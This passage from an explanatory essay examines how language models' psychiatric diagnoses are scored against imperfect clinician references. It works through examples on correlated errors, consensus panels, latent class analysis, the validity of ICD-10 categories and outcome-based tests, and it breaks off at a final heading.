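Low reliability limits validity. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a test whose scores on two occasions correlate at 0.40. Its correlation with even a perfect measure of the same thing can't exceed √0.40, or about 0.63. High reliability raises that limit, but it doesn't make the test right. In *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, GPT-4 was given medical exam cases in five styles of prompt. With four of the styles, its correct diagnoses were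 no more repeatable than its incorrect ones.

In Lin's results, most raters gave coherent scores across the eight symptoms, but this had almost no relation to accuracy when Lin compared all the raters (a correlation of 0.02). A model can base every symptom score on one general impression of a person, so its scores can be coherent even if that impression is wrong. Agreement across rewordings was a better sign of accuracy (a correlation of 0.71). It was mainly useful for spotting fragile set-ups, because choosing each model's most stable configuration did no better than using the questionnaire's own wording with digits for answers.

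Taking a majority vote over several runs also makes the answers more consistent, but it can make them less accurate. If a model is right about a patient in 70% of runs, the majority of three independent runs will be right 78% of the time. If it is right in only 30% of runs, the majority will be right 22% of the time.

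## What does accuracy mean when the reference is a clinician's judgement?

A model's accuracy score is the share of cases in which its diagnosis matches the clinician's. If the clinician is sometimes wrong, the score can count a correct diagnosis as an error, or count a wrong one as correct because the model made the same mistake. Whether the score is too low or too high depends mainly on whether the model and the clinician make the same errors.

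### How a perfect model scores 87%

Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients have a disorder, and the clinician who provides the reference diagnoses has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The clinician diagnoses the disorder in 240 of the 300 patients who have it and misses it in 60. Of the other 700, the clinician correctly rules out the disorder in 630 and wrongly diagnoses it in 70.

A model that is always right agrees with the clinician on 240 + 630 = 870 patients, so it scores 87%. Its apparent sensitivity is only 240/310 = 0.77, because the clinician's 70 false diagnoses count as cases the model missed. A model that always copies the clinician scores 100%, although it is right about only 870 patients.

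| Model | Truly right | Matches the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 100% | 87% |
| Has the clinician's error rates, but errs independently | 87% | 78% |
| Copies the clinician | 87% | 100% |

The second row comes from a general formula. Let p be the prevalence, S and C the reference's sensitivity and specificity, and s and c the model's. In a patient with the disorder, both diagnose it with probability Ss and both miss it with probability (1 − S)(1 − s). The same reasoning applies to patients without the disorder, so the expected score is

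p[Ss + (1 − S)(1 − s)] + (1 − p)[Cc + (1 − C)(1 − c)].

The apparent sensitivity is the share of the reference's positive diagnoses that the model also makes:

[pSs + (1 − p)(1 − C)(1 − c)] / [pS + (1 − p)(1 − C)].

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the model's errors are independent of the clinician's. Among patients who have the disorder, the model must be no more likely to miss those the clinician missed than the others, and the same must hold for false diagnoses among patients who do not have it.

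Without that assumption, the score depends on how many errors the model and the reference share. With only two possible answers, the score equals 1 − m − r + 2b, where m is the model's error rate, r is the reference's error rate, and b is the proportion of patients both get wrong. The score therefore overstates the model's true accuracy whenever the model shares more than half of the reference's errors.

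A model's true accuracy can differ from its rate of agreement with the reference diagnoses by at most the reference's error rate, however many diagnoses are possible. GPT-4.0 matched 71.7% of discharge diagnoses in the six-centre Chinese study. If 15% of the discharge diagnoses were wrong, the model's true accuracy could have been from about 57% to 87%.

### Do models and clinicians make the same mistakes?

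Foody reports in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (2023) that an imperfect reference usually makes a classifier look worse than it is when their errors are independent, but can make it look better when their errors are strongly correlated. One of Foody's simulations pairs a classifier that is right half the time with a reference that is wrong about 30% of cases. If the classifier shares all of the reference's errors, the two agree on 80% of cases.

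Even a moderate correlation between the results of a test and its reference can make the test look more sensitive than it is. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives the example of a test that detects 80% of infections, compared with a reference that detects 50% and never gives a false positive. If the two results are independent among infected people, the test's apparent sensitivity is 80%. If their correlation is 0.4, it rises to 96%.

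Language models can make the same errors as psychiatrists for several reasons. They learned about mental disorders partly from text that clinicians wrote, so they may have picked up common habits, such as giving obsessions more weight than subtle signs of psychosis. In studies of hospital records, the model reads notes written by the doctors who treated the patient, and these can leak the doctors' diagnosis. Clinicians and models may also both misdiagnose a mild or unusual form of a disorder because it is harder to recognize, even if neither has influenced the other.

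Little is known about how much a model's errors overlap with clinicians' errors in psychiatric diagnosis. When Lenz and colleagues compared symptom ratings, GPT-5.1 and the clinicians erred in partly different ways, so a model doesn't simply reproduce clinicians' judgement. But that study used a separate panel as its reference. A model has more opportunity to share the reference's errors when the reference is a hospital diagnosis.

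If researchers know the reference's error rates, they can correct for them. The clinician in the example, who has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, diagnosed 31% of patients. A formula in *A Bayesian Approach to Latent Class Modeling* (Laliberté, Joseph and Gold, 2015) gives the true prevalence as (0.31 + 0.9 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.30. The correction can be large for rare disorders. If 1% of a population has a recorded diagnosis of schizophrenia, and the records have a sensitivity and specificity of 99.5%, only about 0.5% of the population has the disorder.

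Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives similar formulas for a test's own accuracy. They are of limited use here because nobody knows the true error rates of psychiatrists' ICD-10 diagnoses. A correction that assumes the model's errors are independent of the clinician's can also make the estimate worse. For the copying model, it gives a sensitivity of 1.33, which researchers would recognise as impossible. But if a model with a true sensitivity of 0.80 shared twice as many errors with the clinician as chance would produce, the corrected figure would be 0.89, which looks plausible.

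### Is there a true diagnosis?

The example assumes that each patient either has the disorder or doesn't, whatever the clinician thinks. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) disputes this for medicine in general. It describes a diagnosis as a judgement within a professional tradition, which depends on the available treatments, the institution's protocols and the observer's training. In one of its examples, WHO's criteria for myeloma, a blood cancer, require at least 10% of the cells in a bone marrow sample to be clonal plasma cells, but experts who read the same sample disagree often enough to change some diagnoses. On this view, a model's score of 94% measures its agreement with human judgements and doesn't show that it is right about 94% of patients.

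The objection applies more strongly to some parts of an ICD-10 diagnosis than to others. WHO could have required five symptoms for a mild depressive episode instead of four, and no fact about Marta would have proved it wrong. But it is a question of fact whether she was elated for nine days three years ago, and the answer decides between bipolar disorder and a depressive episode. A clinician who never asked about mania has made a mistake, even if both categories are human inventions.

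The arithmetic therefore still makes sense if the "true" diagnosis means the one that someone who knew all the relevant facts would reach by applying the ICD-10 rules correctly. It makes less sense where the rules leave the answer open, as in borderline cases of schizotypal disorder. Whether the ICD-10 categories correspond to anything beyond the rules is a separate question.

### Two ways to answer nine cases

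The nine ICD-10 cases that Boberg and colleagues gave to doctors show how much a model's score can depend on the choice of reference. A model that always gave the researchers' reference diagnosis would differ from one that always gave the doctors' most common answer only on Cases 1 and 2. The reference diagnosis in both cases was schizophrenia, but doctors most often chose obsessive-compulsive disorder in Case 1 and personality disorder in Case 2.

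| Scored against | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' reference | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| The doctors' most common answer | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| One randomly chosen doctor per case | 65.7% on average | 66.3% on average |

The last row shows the average share of doctors who gave the same answer as each model. If a study used one doctor's diagnosis as its reference, as studies of hospital records often do, the two models would score almost the same. No model's expected score could be above 66.3% on these cases, because the best guess at a randomly chosen doctor's diagnosis is the most common one.

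Two randomly chosen doctors agreed only about 55% of the time. Model B would therefore match a doctor more often than another doctor would, just by giving the most popular answer.

In Cases 1 and 2, there is good reason to prefer the researchers' reference diagnosis over the doctors' most popular answer. The researchers designed each case to meet the ICD-10 criteria for a particular disorder, and the doctors' errors followed a pattern. A larger survey would cancel out random errors, but in Case 1 it would only make the vote for obsessive-compulsive disorder more certain. The reference is still a judgement, and a doctor could reasonably argue that the signs of psychosis in a case were too faint to decide the diagnosis.

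Disagreement in the reference can also hide a real difference in skill. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists labelled each image, and their majority view became the reference. Three other radiologists and several models, including GPT-5.1, read the same images. These three radiologists matched the reference 95% of the time when the first five all agreed, but only 63% when they split three to two.

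The radiologists' F1 score for identifying support devices on X-rays fell from 0.98 on the clearest images to 0.72 on the most disputed ones. The models scored about 0.76 on both, so someone who saw only the disputed images would conclude that the models were better than the radiologists.

Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting scores separately for each level of expert agreement. In the nine-case survey, a model that missed bipolar disorder in Case 5 would have made an error that only 6% of doctors made. We would learn much less about a model that missed schizotypal disorder in Case 4, because most doctors missed it too.

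### Building a better reference

Researchers can improve a reference by collecting better information about each patient, by asking more experts, or both.

A structured interview standardises the questions, which removes one reason for clinicians to disagree. It takes time and a trained interviewer, and the result depends heavily on what the patient will disclose. In the Norwegian study *Does method matter?*, a specially trained social worker interviewed 55 patients for an average of 90 minutes each. The reference was the consensus of experienced psychiatrists and psychologists, who also had medical records and information from relatives. Against that reference, the interview had a sensitivity of 46% and a specificity of 95% for schizophrenia.

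These figures depend on which method counts as correct. The interview identified schizophrenia in 17 patients and the consensus team in 35, and 16 patients were identified by both. If the interview were the reference, the team would have a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of only 50%, and would appear to overdiagnose schizophrenia badly. These numbers don't establish which method was better. One reason to trust the team more is that patients may conceal symptoms. In an earlier study that the Norwegian researchers cite, about 14% of patients with a first admission for psychosis denied all their psychotic symptoms, and another third revealed only some.

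Structured interviews can do much better than this. *Psychometric properties of Structured Clinical Interview for DSM‐5 Disorders‐Clinician Version (SCID‐5‐CV)* evaluated a newer version of the interview in 245 patients in Tehran. Its agreement with the reference diagnosis reached a kappa of 0.90 for schizophrenia and related disorders, but only 0.34 for anxiety disorders.

#### Consensus panels

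A panel of experts can catch an individual's oversight, but it takes several people's time. The three senior psychiatrists in the study by Lenz and colleagues spent about three hours agreeing on the symptoms in each half-hour interview. A panel also can't correct an error that most of its members share. Senior members may sway the others, so an agreed answer can amount to one person's opinion.

In many studies, researchers ask a third expert to settle disagreements between two others, as Presacan and colleagues did for the Romanian notes. Elangovan and colleagues argue that researchers should treat the third expert's decision as just another opinion, because a different expert might have decided the other way.

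Readers often can't tell how good a panel was. In *The LEADING guideline*, Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues (2025) drew up 20 items that studies should report about expert diagnoses, such as the experts' training and how they resolved disagreements. They checked 30 studies from 2022 and 2023 and found that, on average, a third of the items were missing. Most of the studies didn't report how well the experts had agreed.

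#### Spitzer's LEAD standard

In 1983, Robert Spitzer proposed a more demanding reference standard for testing a structured interview. He called it LEAD, for longitudinal, expert and all data. Experts follow the patient over time instead of relying on one examination, and they base the diagnosis on every available source, including records and relatives.

LEAD could correct the mistake that matters most in Marta's case. If her doctor forgot to ask about mania but her sister later described the nine days of elation, a LEAD panel would diagnose bipolar disorder. A model given only the admission note would then be marked wrong because it lacked the sister's account. The same could happen in the six-centre study. A LEAD reference can show how often an early diagnosis was wrong, but a second reference, from experts who read only the same note, is needed to tell whether the model reasoned badly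 or lacked information.

The LEAD method is slow. In *Diagnostic validity of the MINI-KID disorder classifications*, a Swedish study of children and adolescents, six experts with an average of 24 years' experience reviewed medical records. Two of them read six months of each patient's records, diagnosed the patient separately, then discussed the case until they agreed. Another Swedish study, *Diagnostic efficiency and validity of the DSM-oriented Child Behavior Checklist*, required at least six months of follow-up, plus either three further visits, significant information from a teacher or an assessment by a senior clinician. The time required is one reason LEAD is rare. Rocha Neto and colleagues tried to include it in their review of diagnostic interviews, but their search found few studies.

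Giving the experts all the data can also undermine their independence. The assessors in the second Swedish study saw the results of the original diagnostic interview, which may have influenced them. The same problem affects research on language-based tools. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* compares a system's estimates with the average ratings of two or three psychotherapists. The therapists had clinical histories and questionnaire scores, but they also read the participants' written answers, so a misleading answer could have led both the system and the therapists to the same error.

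Researchers can also apply LEAD to existing records. In *Using data linkage to electronic patient records*, a psychiatrist went through each patient's entire electronic record to complete an enhanced version of the OPCRIT checklist, and the most likely diagnosis was coded in ICD-10. This avoids new visits, but the reference diagnosis can draw only on what earlier clinicians wrote down.

#### Keeping the disagreement

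Researchers can keep every expert's opinion instead of forcing a consensus. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) points out that a majority label hides the difference between a two-to-one vote and a unanimous one. The label for Case 1 in the nine-case survey could be "41% obsessive-compulsive disorder, 37% schizophrenia, 22% other". A model might then score 0.41 points for the first diagnosis, 0.37 for the second and almost nothing for an answer that hardly any doctor gave. Unlike a right-or-wrong score, this method distinguishes a defensible answer from an absurd one.

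*How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) proposes a related approach that compares a model's answers with the range of expert opinions. It found that experts often differed more from one another than the models did from the experts' consensus, so a model's score could change considerably depending on which expert served as the reference.

A useful distribution requires many opinions. The survey had about 211 per case, while most studies of psychiatric records have two or three. If 70% of psychiatrists would diagnose a patient with depression and 30% with bipolar disorder, all three members of a panel would choose depression only about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34), and the majority would choose bipolar disorder 22% of the time. The distribution also shows only what clinicians think, so if most of them overlook the signs of psychosis, a model will score better by overlooking them too.

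### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Latent class analysis treats the true diagnosis as unobserved, or "latent", and estimates it from the pattern of agreement between raters. It also estimates how common the disorder is and how accurate each rater is, without assuming that any rater is always right.

Two raters in one population don't provide enough information to estimate each rater's accuracy. Suppose two clinicians independently assess the 1,000 patients from the first example, each with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. They will both diagnose the disorder in 199 patients and both rule it out in 579, and each will diagnose it in 111 patients in whom the other rules it out. Because these four counts must add up to 1,000, they provide only three independent pieces of information, but there are five unknowns: the prevalence and each clinician's sensitivity and specificity.

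Many combinations of prevalence and clinician accuracy would produce the same table of counts. The disorder could affect 30% of the patients, as in the example, or it could affect 48%, with two clinicians who never make a false diagnosis but each recognise only 64% of cases.

Adding a third clinician can distinguish the two scenarios. Three yes-or-no answers have eight possible combinations, which provide seven independent pieces of information for seven unknowns. If the third clinician is as accurate as the other two, all three will diagnose about 154 patients in the first scenario and 128 in the second.

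A second population can also help. In Hui and Walter's method, two raters assess two groups in which the disorder is not equally common. Each group provides three pieces of information, which gives six in total for estimating six unknowns: two prevalences and four measures of accuracy. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the other conditions: each test (here, each rater) must be equally accurate in both groups, and the tests' errors must be independent.

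The first condition is hard to meet in psychiatry. A researcher might compare a general practice with a specialist psychosis clinic because schizophrenia is much more common in the clinic. But the clinic's patients probably have more obvious symptoms, so the same psychiatrist may recognise schizophrenia more easily there.

Correlated errors are an even greater problem. Suppose the three raters are a clinician and two language models, each with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The models always agree with each other, while the clinician's errors are independent of theirs. Latent class analysis will then estimate a sensitivity and specificity of 1 for both models, but 0.64 and 0.84 for the clinician, because it treats the models' agreement as evidence of accuracy. Real models don't agree perfectly, but models trained on similar text could produce a milder version of the same error.

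Researchers can allow for correlations between raters, but each pair of raters adds two unknowns, one for patients with the disorder and one for those without. With three raters, there are then 13 unknowns and only seven pieces of information to estimate them from. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes how analysts reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that some values are equal or that some raters are independent. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reports that different assumptions about correlation can fit the data equally well but produce different estimates of accuracy.

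Laliberté and colleagues proposed a latent class analysis of schizophrenia in Quebec's health insurance records, using three indicators: a recorded diagnosis, a prescription for antipsychotic drugs, and a hospital stay or psychiatric procedure. These are unlikely to be independent. A doctor who wrongly diagnoses schizophrenia will probably also prescribe an antipsychotic, so the second indicator will often repeat the first one's error.

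### Can a model outperform the people who wrote the answers?

A reference that is more accurate than individual psychiatrists can help show that a model outperforms them. Suppose three psychiatrists each diagnose 80% of patients correctly, there are two possible diagnoses, and their errors are independent. Their majority vote will be right about 90% of the time. A model that is right 85% of the time is more accurate than each of the three, and comparing it with the majority vote could help show this.

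This comparison is fair only if the psychiatrists being tested see the same material as the model and did not help write the reference answers. The Seoul study by Bang and colleagues broadly meets these conditions, because the reference diagnoses came from a published casebook that the residents had no part in writing. Its result supports the claim that GPT-4 came closer to the casebook's answers than the residents did. To conclude that GPT-4 was the better diagnostician, we would also have to trust the casebook and accept that the model didn't benefit from having seen it.

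A study that uses psychiatrists' diagnoses as the reference cannot show that a model outperformed those psychiatrists, because the best possible result is complete agreement with them. In the six-centre study, any disagreement between GPT-4.0 and the discharge diagnosis counted as an error, even if GPT-4.0 had correctly identified something the hospital had missed.

A high score can also mean that a model is more conventional than the average clinician, as Model B is in the nine-case example. Predictable answers may help a service that wants consistency, but they aren't evidence of greater insight.

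To find out whether a model is better than its reference, researchers need evidence from outside the reference, such as what happened to the patients later or a fresh review by other experts. Reviewing only the cases in which the model and the reference disagree is called discrepancy analysis. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues note that experts generally advise against it because the results are biased.

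The first example shows why. If the reviewers are always right, they will side with the perfect model on all 130 disagreements and raise its score from 87% to 100%. The copying model has no disagreements to review, so its score stays at 100% and the two models appear equally good. If the reviewers also checked 100 randomly chosen cases in which the copying model agreed with the clinician, they would find about 13 errors.

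## Is a diagnosis that matches the psychiatrist's also a valid one?

A diagnosis that matches the psychiatrist's is not necessarily valid. A psychiatrist and a model can both apply ICD-10 correctly and agree on a category that is of little use to the patient. For example, both might diagnose paranoid schizophrenia (F20.0) rather than the hebephrenic form (F20.1). That may well be correct under ICD-10, but WHO dropped these subtypes from ICD-11. According to *Clusters, lines and webs*, there was too little evidence that the subtypes predicted the course of the illness or the response to treatment.

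A diagnosis can fail because the patient doesn't fit the category or because the category doesn't pick out anything real or useful. *A Critical Overview of the Validity of the Current Concept*, a review of bipolar disorder, treats the first as a problem of diagnostic validity and the second as a problem of nosological validity (nosology is the classification of diseases). Studies that score a model against psychiatrists' diagnoses address only diagnostic validity. The two problems are hard to separate in psychiatry because, as *The future of diagnosis in clinical neurosciences* points out, nobody can establish who has a disorder without referring to the diagnosis.

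### Five tests for a category

The American psychiatrists Eli Robins and Samuel Guze proposed the classic five tests for the validity of a diagnostic category in *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness* (1970). The last column of the table summarises how well psychiatric disorders met them about 40 years later, according to *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V*.

| Test | Question | Later evidence |
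|---|---|---|
| Clinical description | Do the patients have similar symptoms, backgrounds and triggers? | Symptoms still define the categories |
| Laboratory studies | Do scans, psychological tests or post-mortems reveal a distinctive abnormality? | No abnormality is specific to one disorder |
| Separation from other disorders | Can exclusion rules keep other illnesses out of the group? | Patients with several disorders are the rule |
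| Follow-up | Do the patients keep the diagnosis and have similar outcomes? | Many diagnoses change, for example from depression to bipolar disorder |
| Family study | Is the disorder more common among close relatives? | One family often has several disorders |

Robins and Guze applied the method to schizophrenia and concluded from follow-up and family studies that patients with a good prognosis had a different illness rather than a mild form of schizophrenia. Their result later supported the DSM-III distinction between schizophrenia and schizophreniform disorder, which remains in DSM-5.

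Guze later tested the diagnosis again in *A Follow-up and Family Study of Schizophrenia* (Guze, Cloninger and colleagues, 1983). Researchers assessed 500 patients at a clinic in St Louis, then reassessed them and examined their relatives "blind". Patients who met the criteria for schizophrenia had highly consistent diagnoses over many years.

Few other categories have done as well. *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* recounts that DSM-III's developers concentrated on reliability and hoped that validation would follow. In 2012, a contributor to *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis* called the categories' failure to meet the Robins and Guze standards "the great shock of the past forty years".

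### Useful without being valid

Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, argued that the five tests were flawed because Robins and Guze assumed that disorders were separate entities and did not consider that two disorders might merge into each other. For example, evidence that schizophrenia runs in families is equally compatible with a separate disorder and with a continuous range of illness.

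For a category defined by its symptoms, Kendell and Jablensky therefore required a "zone of rarity", meaning that patients with intermediate symptoms must be uncommon. In an invented example, psychiatrists place 600 patients on a scale from 1 (only mood symptoms) to 6 (only psychotic symptoms) and diagnose schizophrenia in those who score 4 or higher.

| Position on the scale | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
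|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, with a zone of rarity | 200 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 200 |
| Patients, without one | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Share who relapse | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |

In both populations, the rule gives 300 patients the diagnosis. But if clinicians sometimes differ by one point, they can disagree on the diagnosis of only 40 patients in the first population and 200 in the second. So some of the disagreement among psychiatrists may come from a lack of natural boundaries, and a better model could not remove it.

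In the second population, 50% of the patients with the diagnosis relapse, compared with 20% of the others. The diagnosis helps predict relapse even though it divides a continuum. It therefore has what Kendell and Jablensky call utility, meaning that it provides worthwhile information about prognosis or treatment, or leads to testable ideas about causes. A sudden jump in relapse between 3 and 4 would be evidence of a real boundary, but the rate rises by the same ten points at every step.

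In their view, a category is either valid or not, whoever uses it, but its utility depends on the purpose. Schizophrenia may be an invaluable concept for a psychiatrist but of little use to a geneticist. The DSM-IV definition predicts a poor outcome well, largely because it requires the illness to have already lasted a long time, while a broader definition is better for studying heritability.

Kendell and Jablensky (2003) accepted a few categories as valid, including Down's syndrome and Huntington's disease, which have clear genetic markers. Most attempts to find boundaries between the common disorders had failed by then, but they thought researchers had seldom done the right kind of study. They concluded that validity was unproven for most categories, not that the categories were false.

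### Dimensions, clusters and practical kinds

High blood pressure also shades into normal blood pressure, and doctors still find the diagnosis worth making, so one could argue that Kendell and Jablensky set the bar too high. They concede the point about the line between illness and health, but reply that doctors can usually tell one physical disease from another by its cause or pathology, whereas psychiatrists have to rely on symptoms.

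Another response is to give up the boundaries. *New diagnosis in psychiatry* describes the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP), which replaces disorders with more than 100 narrow dimensions, such as insomnia and suspiciousness. These are grouped into six broad spectra, with a general factor above them for what all mental health problems share. Marta would get a profile of scores instead of F32.10. Statistical evidence supports this kind of regrouping. *DSM Disorders Disappear in Statistical Clustering of Psychiatric Symptoms* reports that when Miri Forbes and colleagues sorted the symptoms in DSM-5 by how they occur together, the symptoms of major depression did not stay together as one group.

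Measuring symptoms on dimensions doesn't remove the need for a cut-off, because a doctor still has to decide whether to prescribe lithium. HiTOP also describes which problems occur together but isn't meant to explain why, as *Realism Affords HiTOP Explanatory Power* (2026) notes.

Fried (2026), in *Mental Disorders as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, argues that symptoms, life circumstances and biology cluster because some make others more likely, as when a sleepless night leads to poor concentration. In his view, the clusters are real but have blurred edges, so people have to decide where to draw the boundaries between categories. As a warning, he cites the category "fish", which groups animals by superficial resemblance although a lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to many other fish. Fried's view casts doubt on symptom counts. For example, Marta's disturbed sleep and poor concentration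 count as two symptoms in ICD-10, but the first may be causing the second.

Philosophers who call mental disorders "practical kinds" judge a diagnostic category by how well it serves the purpose people created it for, not by whether it matches a division in nature. This fits how psychiatrists use diagnoses, but on this view a diagnosis can be called valid only for a specified purpose. Fried likewise doubts that any one system can serve clinicians, researchers and policymakers equally well.

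### What should a model aim at?

The goal could be for a model to apply ICD-10 as written. Anyone could then check its answer against a public text, and a diagnosis made in Lima would mean the same as one made in Warsaw. Health statistics and clinical trials depend on this consistency, and Kendell and Jablensky think that most trials should use precisely defined syndromes whether or not they are valid. But a model that followed the rules perfectly would also reproduce whatever is arbitrary in them, such as the cutoff between three symptoms and four. Borderline cases such as Marta's may also have no single answer.

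A model could instead aim to diagnose as experienced psychiatrists do, since they may notice things that a list of symptoms leaves out. But expert practice varies from place to place. *Variability in clinical diagnoses during the ICD-8 and ICD-10 era* (Nordgaard, Jessen and colleagues, 2016) compared the main discharge diagnoses at five public, university-affiliated psychiatric departments in Copenhagen that served similar populations. From 2001 to 2010, mood disorders were the main diagnosis for 20% of patients in one department and 35% in another. Schizotypal disorder accounted for 7.6% in one department and between 1.4% and 2.6% in the other four.

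That outlier has a history going back to the 1970s, when a psychiatrist trained in the United States introduced the concept of schizotypy to Danish practice while working in department 1, and taught the people who later ran department 2. They studied the schizophrenia spectrum there for decades. A model trained on department 2's records would learn this tradition along with the symptoms. It would look accurate in department 2 but would probably diagnose schizotypal disorder too often elsewhere. Nordgaard and colleagues could not rule out differences between the patients as an explanation. However, they had expected ICD-10's explicit criteria to make the departments more alike than under ICD-8, and found no sign of this.

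The remaining option is to predict what will happen to the patient and which treatment will help. Patients have good reason to care more about this than about the name of the disorder. This approach also has a long tradition, and Kendell and Jablensky quote Goodwin and Guze's slogan that "diagnosis is prognosis".

Treatment changes the outcomes used to test a diagnosis. Suppose that 60 of 100 people with bipolar disorder would have a manic episode within five years without treatment, compared with 10 of 100 people with depression. If doctors treat the people diagnosed with bipolar disorder and prevent episodes in half of those 60, the gap between the groups shrinks from 50 people to 20. The diagnosis then looks less informative because it led to effective treatment. Outcomes also depend on the services available, since a hospital with fewer beds will readmit fewer people. And a prediction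 alone doesn't explain what is wrong with the patient.

A tool that returns an ICD-10 code should at least apply the ICD-10 rules, because the code has no other agreed meaning. Outcomes are the better test of whether the code was useful. Matching experts is the weakest of the three as a final goal, although expert opinion is useful evidence where the rules are unclear.

### Following patients instead of totals

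Hospital statistics can be misleading about how stable diagnoses are. The table shows the combined figures for the five Copenhagen departments. The numbers of patients per year are the published totals divided by the length of each period, six years for the first and ten for the second.

| | Share, 1980–85 (ICD-8) | Share, 2001–10 (ICD-10) | Patients per year, 1980–85 | Patients per year, 2001–10 |
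|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 14.0% | 23.4% | 1,229 | 1,208 |
| Mood disorders | 15.5% | 24.7% | 1,223 | 1,200 |
| Personality disorders | 10.3% | 4.1% | 913 | 225 |
| All diagnoses | 100% | 100% | 8,488 | 5,190 |

Schizophrenia's share rose by two-thirds, but the number of patients with schizophrenia hardly changed. The share grew because the departments discharged far fewer people with other diagnoses, perhaps because they had lost more than half of their beds and admitted only the most seriously ill. (The paper describes a dramatic increase in yearly discharges, but its own totals show a decrease.) Nordgaard and colleagues partly attribute the rise to the rules, since Danish psychiatrists had mainly reserved the ICD-8 diagnosis for chronic, severe illness and ICD-10 requires only one month of symptoms. Broader criteria could still have led psychiatrists to diagnose schizophrenia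 more readily, while fewer admissions kept the number of patients steady.

Only studies that follow individuals can show whether a diagnosis lasts. Another Danish study, *Diagnostic stability among chronic patients with functional psychoses*, counted changes of diagnosis in several ways. One measure multiplies the number of changes by the number of different diagnoses. A patient diagnosed with F20, then F31, then F20, then F31 has three changes and two different diagnoses, for a score of 6. A patient diagnosed with F32, then F31, then F25, then F20 also has three changes but scores 12, because all four diagnoses are different. Another measure counts only moves between the schizophrenia block, the mood block and all other diagnoses. By that measure the first patient is less stable, with three moves to the second patient's one.

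A lasting diagnosis can still be wrong, because doctors may copy it from the old notes, so Guze's team kept the follow-up blind. A diagnosis can also change without having been a mistake. If Marta has her first manic episode two years from now, her diagnosis will change to bipolar disorder (F31), but a depressive episode (F32) is the correct ICD-10 diagnosis today. A model that answered F31 now would be wrong under ICD-10, even though it would have predicted her later diagnosis.

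Such changes are a natural target for prediction, as is treatment response. Zhu, Kou and colleagues (2025) studied the changes in the records of 12,182 inpatients over ten years in *Predicting Conversion From Unipolar Depression to Bipolar Disorder and Schizophrenia*. In *Predicting maintenance lithium response for bipolar disorder from electronic health records*, Hayes, Ben Abdesslem and colleagues (2024) used British primary care records to try to predict which patients would do better on lithium and which on olanzapine. The comparison matters because a patient who recovers on lithium might have recovered on any treatment.

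Both projects used machine learning on health records. Neither tested a chatbot's diagnosis, but a similar design could. Suppose psychiatrists diagnosed 1,000 patients with a depressive episode in 2018, and a model given only the admission notes classifies 100 of them as having bipolar disorder. If 30 of those 100 have a manic episode within five years, compared with 45 of the other 900 (5%), the model's output contains information from the notes that the psychiatrists' diagnosis did not. If only five of the 100 do, the model's disagreement with the psychiatrists had no predictive value. Whoever decides which patients became manic must not know the model's output, and the model should also predict mania better than a simple rule based on age and previous episodes.

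The main tests of language models on hospital records scored them only against psychiatrists' diagnoses, but some 2026 research on language uses outside measures. *Replicability and Validity of a New Artificial-Intelligence Assessment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2026) presents a model that estimates the severity of post-traumatic stress from automated interviews in which people describe their lives. The researchers registered the model before testing it on 346 new participants. Its scores correlated at 0.38 with a symptom checklist, so the two shared about 14% of their variance. Each increase of one standard deviation in the score was associated with $696.50 more in spending on mental health care.

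No diagnosing psychiatrist directly controls spending, so this is one of the more independent tests. It is still imperfect, because people get more care once they have a diagnosis, and some very ill people never seek help. The model also produces a severity score for one condition rather than choosing among ICD-10 diagnoses.

### Predicting the next diagnosis

*AI may aid in the timely diagnosis of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder*, from Aarhus University in Denmark, describes an algorithm that estimates whether a patient will be diagnosed with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder within five years. The researchers used the records of 24,449 patients in treatment for other, mostly milder disorders. The algorithm combined more than 1,000 factors, including diagnoses, medication and words in the clinical notes.

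About 13 of every 100 patients whom the algorithm labelled high-risk received one of the diagnoses in that time, compared with about five of every 100 it labelled low-risk. The high-risk label is therefore somewhat informative, but it would be a false alarm for about 87 of every 100 people given it. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, considers this probably too inaccurate for clinical use.

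The ten most influential factors, which included words for social withdrawal and hearing voices, all came from the notes. The algorithm used only the relative frequency of individual words, so it ignored context. Østergaard expects models that can interpret whole sentences to do better.

The outcome in this study is again a clinical diagnosis. A doctor who writes about voices and withdrawal may already suspect schizophrenia and make the diagnosis a year later, in which case the algorithm has partly predicted the doctor's behaviour. Predicting a diagnosis five years ahead is harder than reproducing today's, and the later diagnosis probably rests on better information. But an algorithm trained this way also learns to miss what psychiatrists tend to overlook, and it adopts local diagnostic habits, such as those of the Copenhagen departments.

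According to Neuroscience News' *AI Models Analyze Children's Speech to Predict Future Mental Health*, Chase Antonacci and colleagues analysed recorded interviews about stressful events with more than 200 children aged 9 to 13 who had not yet developed the disorders being predicted. Four language-processing methods predicted better than panels of clinical experts which children would develop a mental disorder over the next six years. Small words such as pronouns and conjunctions were more informative than what the children said about the events. A clinician's suspicions are less likely to explain this result, because the predictions came from the children's speech and not from a doctor's notes.

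### Learning from the manuals' own words

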